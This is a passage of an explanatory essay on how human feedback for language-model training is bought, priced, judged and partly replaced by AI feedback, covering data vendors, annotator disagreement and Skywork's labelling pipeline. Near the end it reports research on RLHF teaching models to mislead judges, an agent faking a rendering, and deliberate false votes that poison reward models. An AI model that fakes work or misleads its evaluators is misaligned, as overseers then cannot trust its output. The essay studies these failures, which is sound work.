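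Vendors outnumber customers. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, an eighth of Surge's revenue that year, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. Most large developers buy from several vendors and can move an order between them in days. OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 after four years but kept buying from Mercor and another vendor, Invisible. Cohere, an early customer of Surge, took its annotation in-house in 2023. Hornstein points out in *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear* that Mercor is also at risk if OpenAI or Anthropic switches to a rival.

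Appen, an Australian company, was once among the largest suppliers of labelled data, mostly for search engines and social networks. In January 2024 it told shareholders that Google was ending a contract that had supplied about $83 million of its $273 million revenue in 2023. Its shares had already lost more than 90% of their 2020 value. Appen had a very large workforce, but developers increasingly wanted specialists such as chemists and lawyers, and its newer rivals were better at finding them.

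Mercor is trying to find other customers. It forecasts that foundation-model makers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with the rest coming from AI start-ups and large companies that want models trained on their own work. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which invested in the November round, expects demand from ordinary businesses to grow as freely available models improve. Both would benefit if these predictions came true. In the first half of 2026, Mercor's other customers together spent about $55 million.

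### Meta buys half of Scale

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then the best-known vendor, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The price was about 16 times Scale's 2024 revenue, so Meta was presumably paying for Wang and for influence over a supplier as well as for annotations.

Contrary Research says that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI then ended their contracts with Scale. Meta's shares carried no votes, so it gained no formal control, but a vendor learns about its customers' models from their orders. A developer that asks for thousands of chemistry problems its model can't solve reveals that the model is weak at chemistry, and the rubrics it approves show what it wants the next version to do. Scale had been receiving such orders from Meta's competitors for years, and the man who had run it was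 now building Meta's models. Other vendors offered much the same service, so Scale's customers could leave without waiting for evidence of a leak.

Surge and Mercor picked up much of the work. Meta itself kept buying from other vendors, so owning nearly half of Scale evidently did not meet all its needs. The Instagram project that Mercor cut short in November 2025, five months after the Scale deal, was for Meta.

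Meta paused its work with Mercor because of the Mercor breach and had not resumed it by July 2026. Yet Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $760 million to $2 billion in the first six months of the year. A vendor can survive the loss of one very large customer while the others are increasing their orders. Scale, by contrast, lost four at once, and losing even one would hurt Mercor much more in a stagnant market.

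### Small change beside the computers

Even $3 billion a year is modest next to what developers spend on computing. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 gives the clearest recent view of a developer's costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent this amount in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.286 billion. Computing took about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue. In 2025 it cost more than Anthropic's entire revenue. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* puts the cost that year at $7.33 billion, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

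Mercor's $559 million from all foundation-model makers in the same six months equals about 6% of Anthropic's computing bill alone. The revenue column in the table adds up to a little under $7 billion a year for six vendors, though the total is rough because two of the figures date from 2024. Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of nearly $18 billion a year and has promised to buy far more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion.

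OpenAI's leaked accounts suggest the same. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

Developers also spend far more on their own staff than Mercor spends on annotators. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Anthropic's stock-based compensation, the shares and options it grants to its about 5,300 employees, came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Even excluding salaries, that is more than five times what Mercor paid its contractors in the same period.

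None of these figures shows what Anthropic pays for human data. The closest comes from a report, repeated by Contrary Research, that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion in one year on reinforcement learning environments. A billion dollars would be about 14% of the company's computing costs for 2025, or about 6% at the rate of early 2026. But Anthropic may not have spent the amount discussed, and part of the cost of an environment is ordinary software engineering, not human judgement.

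The chief executive of Turing, which sells data, estimates that developers spend 10% to 20% as much on data as on computing. Contrary Research uses this estimate to calculate the size of the whole market. It starts with the nearly $700 billion that five large technology companies are investing in 2026, assumes that half goes to computing, and takes 10% to 20% of that half, which gives $35 billion to $70 billion. Even if Turing's estimate is right, the calculation is shaky, because much of the $700 billion pays for data centres that serve users or are rented to other businesses, and companies don't hire annotators in proportion to that spending.

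The conventional market reports are just as hard to believe, because their estimates seem too low. One report's estimate for all data labelling in 2026 is $2.6 billion, which is less than Mercor's annualised revenue in October. The vendors' own sales suggest a total in the high single-digit billions of dollars. That total excludes work by developers' own staff and by smaller vendors, and Handshake, Mercor and micro1 are growing so fast that any total is out of date within months.

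### What free feedback is worth

These accounts do not include users' clicks and corrections. A developer pays to store and process them but does not buy them, and their value appears, if at all, in later revenue. Anthropic sells no advertising and earns its money from subscriptions and usage charges, so feedback increases the revenue of a company like that only if it makes people use the product more.

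Many people in the industry believe that feedback from users protects the largest companies. They reason that more users supply more feedback, which improves the product and attracts still more users, while a newcomer has no users with which to start the cycle.

Some of the evidence supports this. A competitor without a busy product can't copy Cursor's frequent retraining at any price, because the retraining depends on users' reactions to the developer's own latest model. Having more users also helps a developer measure effects as small as Meta's extra hearts and draw on a wider variety of users, which helped in Jin and colleagues' WildChat experiment.

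But more feedback of the same kind soon adds little. Under the rule Aouad and colleagues found, a company with a billion comparisons would get only 13% more out of them than one with ten million. The exact percentage means little, because real clicks are noisier and far less evenly spread than the simulated judgements behind the rule. Still, the rule suggests that a company needs a lot of users to compete, but not nearly as many as ChatGPT has.

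Anthropic's history is a harder problem for the theory. It kept its opt-in rule until the autumn of 2025, yet its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.585 billion in 2025. It started behind OpenAI and Google, with much less free feedback than either could collect, and still caught up with them in the quality of its models. (The even faster growth of 2026 came after the change of policy, so it is weaker evidence.)

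The vendors' customer lists are also evidence against the theory that free user feedback can replace paid experts. OpenAI and Google each have more than a billion users, and both still pay Mercor. Users can show that an answer annoyed them or that they kept a piece of code for a few hours, but very few will spend ten hours explaining what a good merger agreement contains.

A newcomer can also buy some of the feedback it lacks. Arena and Design Arena sell judgements from people who came to compare models for free, and vendors such as Surge sell ready-made datasets. Having one's own users therefore seems to help most when the product collects quick, meaningful reactions, as a code editor does, and the developer can act on them within hours. In law or medicine, having the money to pay experts probably matters more than having many users.

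### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer that lacks both users and money for experts can instead train on the answers of a model whose developer had both. Researchers call this distillation. The developer sends many prompts to a rival's model, records the answers, and trains its own model to predict them. This is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by a model instead of people. If thousands of paid comparisons taught the rival's model to explain a mortgage clearly, a model trained to imitate its explanations picks up some of that clarity without anyone paying for the comparisons again.

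Training on answers from a rival's model can be far cheaper than paying experts to write them. To take invented but plausible numbers, suppose a developer wants 100,000 example answers. Experts who spent an hour on each at $50 an hour would cost $5 million, before the vendor's share. If each answer is 1,000 fragments of text long and the rival charges $10 per million fragments, the same number of answers costs $1,000. The developer can also ask the rival's model which of two answers is better, and use the resulting preference pairs to train its own reward model.

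Academics did this openly from the start. In 2023 one group built Vicuna, one of the models in the WildChat experiments, by training Meta's Llama on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Companies also distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid in their terms of use.

Training on the outputs of another company's model became a dispute between countries in 2026, when Americans accused Chinese developers of doing it to US models on a large scale. The economic complaint is that an American developer pays Mercor for a rubric and pays for the computing needed to improve its model's answers with it, and a competitor then gets much of the benefit for the price of asking the model questions. If enough competitors do this, the developer has less reason to pay for the rubric. The annotator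 gets nothing from the competitor's use or from the developer's own later uses.

How much the copier gains is much less clear. It gets the behaviour of the rival's model, including its mistakes, but not the reward model or rubrics used to train it. The copier therefore has to query the rival's model again whenever that model improves or its own meets a new kind of request. Even then, the gain may be small. Imitating GPT-4o-mini raised Vicuna's score by only two points on the harder of Liu and colleagues' two tests, though that was a small experiment on an old model, and a company with millions of well-chosen prompts could expect to do better. Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much of a finished model's ability came from copying, because a good explanation of a mortgage looks much the same whether or not the model learned to write it from a rival's.

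Chinese developers still pay for human judgement, which suggests that copied answers are not a complete substitute for it. Contrary Research reports that the top six spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, including Surge, and that Chen has travelled to China to meet their executives. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, Mercor intends to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to sign Chinese developers as clients.

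Through this trade, vendors also legally pass what they have learned from one customer to the next. Surge sells to American and Chinese developers, and to the US Army and Air Force. Wang has publicly criticised vendors that serve both sides. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but as of August 2026 it had no comparable control on the sale of training data.

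## How reliable the judgements are

Two people who compare the same pair of answers often choose differently. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Agreement was a little higher in *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), where three doctoral students judged 300 pairs of answers in Chinese and any two of the students agreed on 77% to 80% of them. *TaP* gives 60% to 75% as the usual range in earlier work.

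How much disagreement between annotators matters depends on its cause. An annotator may misread an answer or press the wrong button. The instructions may be vague, so that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Or two annotators may understand the task but want different things from a chatbot, as a believer and an atheist might want different condolence letters. Extra annotators can outvote a mistake, and better instructions can define "helpful", but neither will resolve differences in what people want.

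### What an agreement rate implies

Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, and that each annotator picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. If each contractor picks the better answer with the same probability p, and their errors are independent, then p is about 0.84, since 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. A majority vote of three such annotators would be right 93% of the time. By this reckoning the contractors were good judges, and OpenAI could have had better labels by paying for more votes on each comparison.

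*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the formula some support. Annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, and researchers did so 73% of the time. From these rates, the formula predicts that the majority verdict of three annotators will match a researcher's verdict about 79% of the time. It matched 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator's verdict.

But the same numbers would appear if nobody made a mistake and people simply had different preferences. Suppose that 84% of people truly prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other. Two people picked at random will agree 73% of the time, and a majority vote among three will choose the more popular answer 93% of the time. In this case p measures popularity, and buying more votes only makes the developer more certain of what the majority prefers.

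The formula has a second solution. Annotators who are right only 16% of the time agree just as often as annotators who are right 84% of the time, because they usually give the same wrong answer. Vague instructions that mislead most people in the same way could have this effect. For this reason, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn in *Data Annotation as Measurement* against treating agreement as proof of quality. Agreement is evidence that a measurement is repeatable, but a repeatable measurement can still measure the wrong thing.

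OpenAI gave its main contractors a screening test, but a separate group who took no test agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time. By the formula, the unscreened group would be the better judges. However, OpenAI used the test to find people sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and it is at least as likely that those who passed saw more sides to a question.

### What people disagree about

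In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read examples from two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, to find out why annotators disagree. They set aside pairs on which everyone was close to indifferent, but annotators still disagreed on 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The table shows the main causes the researchers identified, and a single disagreement can have several.

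| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row looks much like annotator error. Somebody presumably missed the mistake, though an annotator may have noticed it and thought it minor. The percentages are rough, because the samples were small and the researchers inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. The researchers also disagreed about some of the causes. Their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

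Still, taste and unclear requests evidently account for much more of the disagreement than carelessness does. Standard reward models don't reflect this. When Zhang and colleagues tested them on pairs that had divided the annotators, the models favoured one answer about as decisively as on pairs where everyone had agreed. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the most contested pairs. Dropping divided pairs makes a dataset look cleaner, but the model then learns nothing from it about how opinion is divided.

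### Whether people agree with themselves

Asking the same person the same question a week later can help show whether their first answer reflected their values or was a slip, because values should persist and a slip probably won't recur. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, similarly distinguishes systematic from random variation, and says a model can learn only the systematic kind.

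Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In the first, PRISM, 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the answers on a 100-point scale (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). There were 683 cases in which one person had rated nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores were at least 15 points apart. One participant gave the same exchange of hellos scores of 10, 50 and 100. In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, 29% of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 15 points.

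Some of this inconsistency comes from imprecise slider placement, since PRISM's participants never saw the number they were choosing. Hardly anyone has a considered view on how good a greeting is, either. But an annotator has to enter a score, and the reward model will learn from it.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent judgements make the combined verdict more lenient. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings may be arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

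People aren't fully consistent even within one sitting. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up by Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 530 of the original participants talked to four models side by side, then rated and ranked them. They ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Yet 92% agreed that their own description of how AI should behave, written two years earlier, still reflected their preferences. People can easily agree with something they wrote themselves, but their general wishes do seem steadier than their scores for particular answers.

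### Length and confidence

Random mistakes cancel out when enough people vote, but a bias that most of them share does not. The best-documented shared bias is a preference for longer replies. When *PRISM-X* participants chose among four opening replies, each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a reply being picked by 1.57. Between two otherwise equal replies, the one 100 characters longer would win about 61% of the time. A reward model that learned this preference would score the longer reply 0.45 higher. With β at 0.1 and both replies equally likely to begin with, the ideal policy would write the longer one 99% of the time.

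Some of that preference is reasonable, because a longer reply can contain more. The replies were also short, at roughly 300 characters, so another 100 made a big difference. But length explained much of what training on these preferences had achieved. The researchers trained one model on everybody's pooled PRISM ratings, and its lead over the original model shrank sharply once they adjusted for length. The preference is also an average, and plenty of annotators must prefer the shorter answer, because length was the most common cause of disagreement in both of the datasets in the table.

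The evidence that people reward a confident style is weaker. In *PRISM-X*, an AI grader scored each model on a ten-point scale for how far it committed to clear positions instead of hedging. Greater commitment had no detectable effect on participants' ratings, but each extra point raised the odds that they ranked a model first by about 7%. In the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues found that participants marked down disclaimers that a model has no personal opinions, though less than they marked down refusals. Neither study shows how often annotators reward a confident mistake, because a model can take a clear position without being more certain than it should be.

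### Careless workers and borrowed answers

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) paid 41 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, to sort uses of "they" in Reddit comments into plural, generic and singular. Hartmann then disregarded the work of 23 of them, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33.

Most of the 23 people Hartmann discarded from the 41 had passed the attention check. The check excluded people who did worse than chance on questions that required them to look up the original discussion, and Hartmann then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. Since 20 people remained out of 48 (the 41 plus seven students), only about eight can have failed the check. Discarding people may not have been the best use of the money. Those Hartmann kept were right 78.5% of the time on average, while a majority vote among all 48, including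 the careless ones, was right 86.2% of the time. Such a vote is expensive, though, because it needs many answers to every question.

The answers also revealed a fault in the task's instructions, which classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural. Many participants called these words generic, which fitted the definition they had read. Hartmann later revised the categories. A developer that had treated every departure from the answer key as carelessness would have missed the fault.

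Annotators who have a chatbot do the work are harder to catch. The retail expert turned to two chatbots when her vendor cut her time, and it is hard to know how many others do the same because they could lose their jobs by admitting it. A vendor that checks for agreement may favour them. In the *TaP* experiment, six language models judged the same 300 pairs as the three students. The students agreed with one another 78% of the time on average, and with the models 83%. Most pairs of models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. An annotator who pasted in a model's verdicts would therefore have looked slightly more reliable than an honest colleague, and two who did so would have looked much more reliable.

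If the model's judgements are that close to people's, the labels may still be usable. But the developer has paid human rates for labels it could have generated itself, and it has lost the human judgements in cases where a person would have disagreed with the model, which is where it most needs them.

### What checks can catch

Vendors publish little about their checks, but academic work describes the standard methods. A project can screen people before they start. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, accepted only Prolific workers with an approval rating above 99% who then got at least nine of ten easy comparisons right. Someone clicking at random would score that high about 1% of the time. But people who pass can later get tired or bored, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to detect annotators whose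 standards drift.

Managers can also hide questions with known answers among the real ones. This catches people who aren't reading, but the questions need undisputed answers, so it is a poor test of judgement on harder material. An annotator who uses a chatbot will pass easily. Giving several people the same task shows who differs from the rest, but that person may be careless, the only expert, or the only one from a particular region, such as Kerala. Repeating a question a week later shows whether people are consistent, which is fairer to those with unusual opinions, but managers then pay for the same judgement twice.

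None of these checks works well if the client can't say what a good judgement is. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. When the researchers chose the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, and with Scale's annotators 38% to 46% of the time. They said their disagreement made Scale's quality control harder. Expert reviewers can help when a task has a right answer, at least until the work becomes too hard for any annotator to judge.

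### Whose judgement the model learns

Even with careful, consistent annotators, a developer could learn the preferences of an unrepresentative group, and outsiders can seldom check. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents for six families of models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Most explained the form of the annotation task, such as whether people compared or edited answers. They gave few details of how the companies had selected and trained annotators or how the annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. They also rarely specified which aim should take priority when helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness conflict. A company may take great care over these matters without documenting it publicly.

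The PRISM dataset shows why it matters who gives the ratings. Its participants were born in 75 countries, and each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. Kirk and colleagues drew panels of up to 100 Americans, used each panel's ratings to pick one chatbot, and calculated how well that chatbot suited everybody else. All-male panels chose worse for the whole population than mixed panels did. All-white panels chose better than mixed ones on average, but worse for people who weren't white.

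No chatbot suited everyone. If an American participant were shown the most popular one and three others picked at random, they would choose the most popular one at most 45% of the time. These results concern models from 2023, and panels of 100 are small enough for chance to affect which model wins. PRISM's participants all spoke English, and the sample still leaned white, Western and educated.

Recruiting a varied group of people doesn't help if all the answers they see are alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people, with representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and their choices varied widely within every country. When the researchers put the same everyday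 requests to 21 language models in English, nearly all the answers leaned secular and individualist, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences.

That figure probably makes the mismatch look worse than it is, because participants could also choose an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model, and the main analysis left out those choices. The evidence about missing options is stronger. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values, so annotators who wanted such an answer usually could not choose one.

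As a simple remedy, the researchers told a single model to write four answers that represent diverse values, and the share of sets with a traditional option rose to 60%. A model learned people's differing preferences better from choices among these answers than from choices among ordinary answers from all 21 models. The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the five countries. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, which lets researchers see how opinions divide.

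### What averaging costs, and what the alternatives cost

Suppose 80 people rate answer A at 70 and answer B at 65, while 20 people rate A at 40 and B at 70. A wins a vote by 80 to 20, but B has the higher average rating, 66 to 64, because the minority's preference is stronger. Preference pairs record only which answer each person preferred, and reinforcement learning then amplifies the majority's choice, so the minority's preference can almost disappear from the trained model's answers.

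Ratings would record how much people care, but one person may give a 70 where another with the same view gives a 50. A developer could instead protect whichever group is worst off. In this example, that also means choosing B, though each member of the majority loses five points. If the majority rated B at only 50, a developer following this rule would still choose B, and 80 people would lose 20 points each so that 20 people could gain 30 each. Someone has to decide which groups count and how much the others should give up for them, and more data won't settle that.

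*Diverging Preferences* proposes a reward model that predicts a spread of scores instead of a single one. It was better than standard reward models at distinguishing pairs of responses that annotators disagreed on from those they agreed on. A chatbot could then ask what the user wants when opinion is split. But the method needs several judgements of each pair, so a fixed budget covers far fewer pairs.

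Another approach is to let people accept more than one answer. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked each of three answers to a question as acceptable or not, with three people judging each question. Someone asked when the country became independent, for instance, might accept both 1957, when Malaya did, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of the 107 questions, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one answer that most of the judges accepted.

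Participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more majority-approved answers, which is close to the 79% observed. That figure is therefore not evidence that the answers reflect distinct cultural viewpoints, although the participants' written reasons suggest that some do. The result still shows that people often find more than one answer acceptable, which a forced choice conceals.

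Personalisation learns each user's preferences separately, so it doesn't need a common answer. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated a model trained on their own earlier feedback 5.8 points higher out of 100 than the original, and a model trained on everyone's pooled feedback 4.3 points higher. Personal training added only about 1.5 points over pooled training, though it kept more of its gain after adjusting for response length. It also requires the developer to keep a record of each person's preferences, and both trained models gave more flattering answers than the original.

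### False feedback on purpose

Users can also give false judgements deliberately, perhaps to make a chatbot recommend a product or to lower a rival's model in Arena's ranking. They can do this without breaking into any system, because the developer asks users for their ratings.

The number of false votes needed to change a result depends on how many honest votes there are on the same subject. If 1,000 honest users split 690 to 310 in favour of A, an attacker needs more than 380 false votes to make B win, which is over a quarter of all the votes. On an obscure subject with ten honest votes, split seven to three, five false votes are enough. Signals that people seldom give are also easy to outnumber with fake ones. At the rate Meta's users give hearts, 1,000 fake hearts would match all the honest ones on a million messages.

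The damage can spread beyond the examples an attacker touches, because a reward model generalises from them. This happened by accident in the *WildReward* experiment, where complaints from users annoyed by refusals made up only 0.3% of the data but led a reward model to score proper refusals lower. An organised group could send the same complaints on purpose. The experiment used a small reward model with no other protection, so a commercial chatbot might change much less.

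Developers can limit how much each account contributes, as OpenAI did with the prompts for InstructGPT, but this works only if accounts are hard to create in bulk. Developers can also compare users' feedback with paid annotators' judgements and discard any feedback that conflicts, keep a separate safety reward that users' clicks don't affect, and test each retrained model before release. A company that retrains every few hours has less time to notice an attack, though it can also undo one sooner.

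Filters for suspicious votes, like agreement checks on annotators, will remove some honest people with unusual opinions. They can also miss an attacker who votes sensibly on everything except the one subject that matters to them.

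## How far training still depends on human judgement

Human judgement is slow, expensive when it comes from experts, and open to bias and deliberate manipulation, so developers have good reasons to use less of it. The three main ways to do so are to have a model compare answers according to written principles, to score answers with an automatic check, and to have a model grade answers against a rubric. All three spare people the most laborious step, judging answers one by one, but people still have other work to do.

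### What people still do

The best-known form of AI feedback guided by principles is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that it uses a list of principles to generate both criticism and preferences. A model answers a request, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model to imitate the rewrites. Next, a model uses a principle to pick the better answer in each of many pairs, and the developer trains a reward model on these choices just as it would on people's. For the dinner invitation, a principle against inventing facts about the user should lead the model to reject the reply that mentions a free weekend, without any annotator reading it.

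People write the principles and have usually shaped the judge as well, because a model that can apply a principle sensibly has typically already been trained on human feedback. Anthropic first used the method to replace human judgements of harmlessness, but still relied on people to judge helpfulness.

In training with verifiable rewards, someone chooses a problem and supplies the correct answer or a set of tests, and a program scores the model's attempts. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a developer can score millions of them. But the program checks only what someone thought to include. Code that sorts a list of names can pass every test and still fail on a name with an accent if none of the tests contained one.

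Rubrics suit work that no program can mark. For example, a lawyer can list what a good brief contains, and a model can then check a particular brief against the list. A language model can also write the rubric, but in Scale AI's experiments it wrote better ones when it had a reference answer, and somebody has to confirm that the answer is good.

The mathematics of training barely changes when a model replaces the human annotator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. If the two probabilities differ systematically, adding more AI labels only makes the reward model match the AI annotator's preferences more precisely. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) therefore treats human and AI labels as separate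 sources of data, and allows for AI labels that don't reflect what people want.

A small sample of human judgements can reveal such a bias. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of a million pairs. If people judge 1,000 of those pairs and pick the longer answer in only 60%, the developer learns that the judge favours longer answers about ten percentage points more often than people do, and can correct for it. The developer would not have found the bias without the human labels, even though they cover only a thousandth of the pairs.

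### How Skywork divided the labelling

The companies behind the largest chatbots don't publish how they divide this work between people and models, but Skywork AI, a Chinese developer, has done so for a family of reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million for training. Checking every pair by hand would have been impractical, so people checked a small part of the collection and models checked the rest.

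The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, a language model wrote notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user seemed to want, and how to judge this particular case. For the pairs that people labelled, annotators corrected the notes and then chose the better answer. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a model run any code. They could also consult leading chatbots but were not allowed to leave the whole decision to one.

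The team used these human labels to find where its reward model was weak. It trained the reward model on pairs labelled by language models, tested it on the pairs labelled by people, and then looked for new pairs resembling those the model got wrong. The team added up to eight new pairs for each wrong prediction. For correct predictions, it added fewer as the reward model's confidence rose, for example four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, given similar human-labelled examples.

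The annotators took no part in the second stage, which covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The team kept a pair if the best reward model so far agreed with its existing label, and otherwise left the decision to language models. It also filtered pairs with a second reward model, trained only on pairs that people had verified. Skywork's own annotators therefore judged at most a million of the 40 million pairs, or 2.5%, although some of the public data already had labels from other people.

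The team ran controlled tests on the first round to measure what each part of the process contributed, averaging scores over several benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better answer. Pairs filtered by people raised the average score by 2.3 points, while pairs filtered by language models alone raised it by 0.1, which could be chance. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points, so some of the benefit of human judgement carried over to pairs that no annotator had seen.

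A separate test compared three ways of working for the annotators:

| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus a model's notes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before the test, reward models trained on the three groups of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may also be due to chance. Unaided people apparently did little better than models working alone. Most of the benefit that Liu, Zeng and colleagues credit to human curation came from people who made the decisions themselves with help from notes, a search engine and other models.

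The quality of the labels also mattered more than their number. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. The discarded pairs also improved the reward model once the team reversed their labels, which suggests that many of the public labels had been wrong.

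The main reason for caution is that newer language models are much stronger than the ones Liu, Zeng and colleagues used, which they suggest may have been too weak to filter well by themselves. The tests also covered only one of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process without people would have taken too long.

### Where a model can replace a person

Results elsewhere range from very good to poor, largely depending on what the judge has to know. According to *A Statistical Perspective*, AI feedback can match human feedback for training models to summarise and hold conversations, at much lower cost, though many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people and models to judge claims about COVID-19 after a debate between two AIs. Models role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were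 right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

Predicting what a particular person will like is harder. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model was given some of a buyer's choices between pairs of options, along with the buyer's reasons, and had to predict the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it beat chance for 79% of buyers. The study concludes that AI feedback may help with preliminary checks but can't reliably replace human evaluation. The buyers' own inconsistency probably accounts for some of the errors. Still, the right answer here depends on the buyer, unlike the truth of a claim about a vaccine, which is the same whoever judges it.

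Replacing human annotators with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove human biases. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes that people overrate the accuracy of assertive answers, and that human and model judges share several biases. A developer that switches to an AI judge because annotators prefer long answers may find that the judge also gives long answers higher ratings.

Models are also biased towards their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. If a judge with this bias supplied the rewards, training would push the policy towards the judge's habits, including its faults. Combining verdicts from several models, as Skywork did,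 should help if each favours a different style. But Epoch was testing how well models do its work, so the result doesn't show how much this bias would distort the training of a reward model.

On long projects, a judge may need the same skills as the worker. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance jobs such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare every result with one that a paid professional produced. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that GPT-5.5 faked a rendering. To catch this, a judge would have to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry. Current agents are worst at operating that kind of software, so an AI judge could easily miss the fake.

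### When a convincing answer beats a correct one

People can miss such tricks too, and training may reward a model for finding them. In the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models with PPO on two tasks. People then judged answers from before and after training, without being told which were which.

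In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model had been trained on judgements of similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take perhaps a quarter of an hour to read.

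In the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two easiest of a problem's tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check code with a few simple tests. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests.

Training made people approve of the answers more often but barely made the answers more correct:

| Task | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
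|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward learned from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
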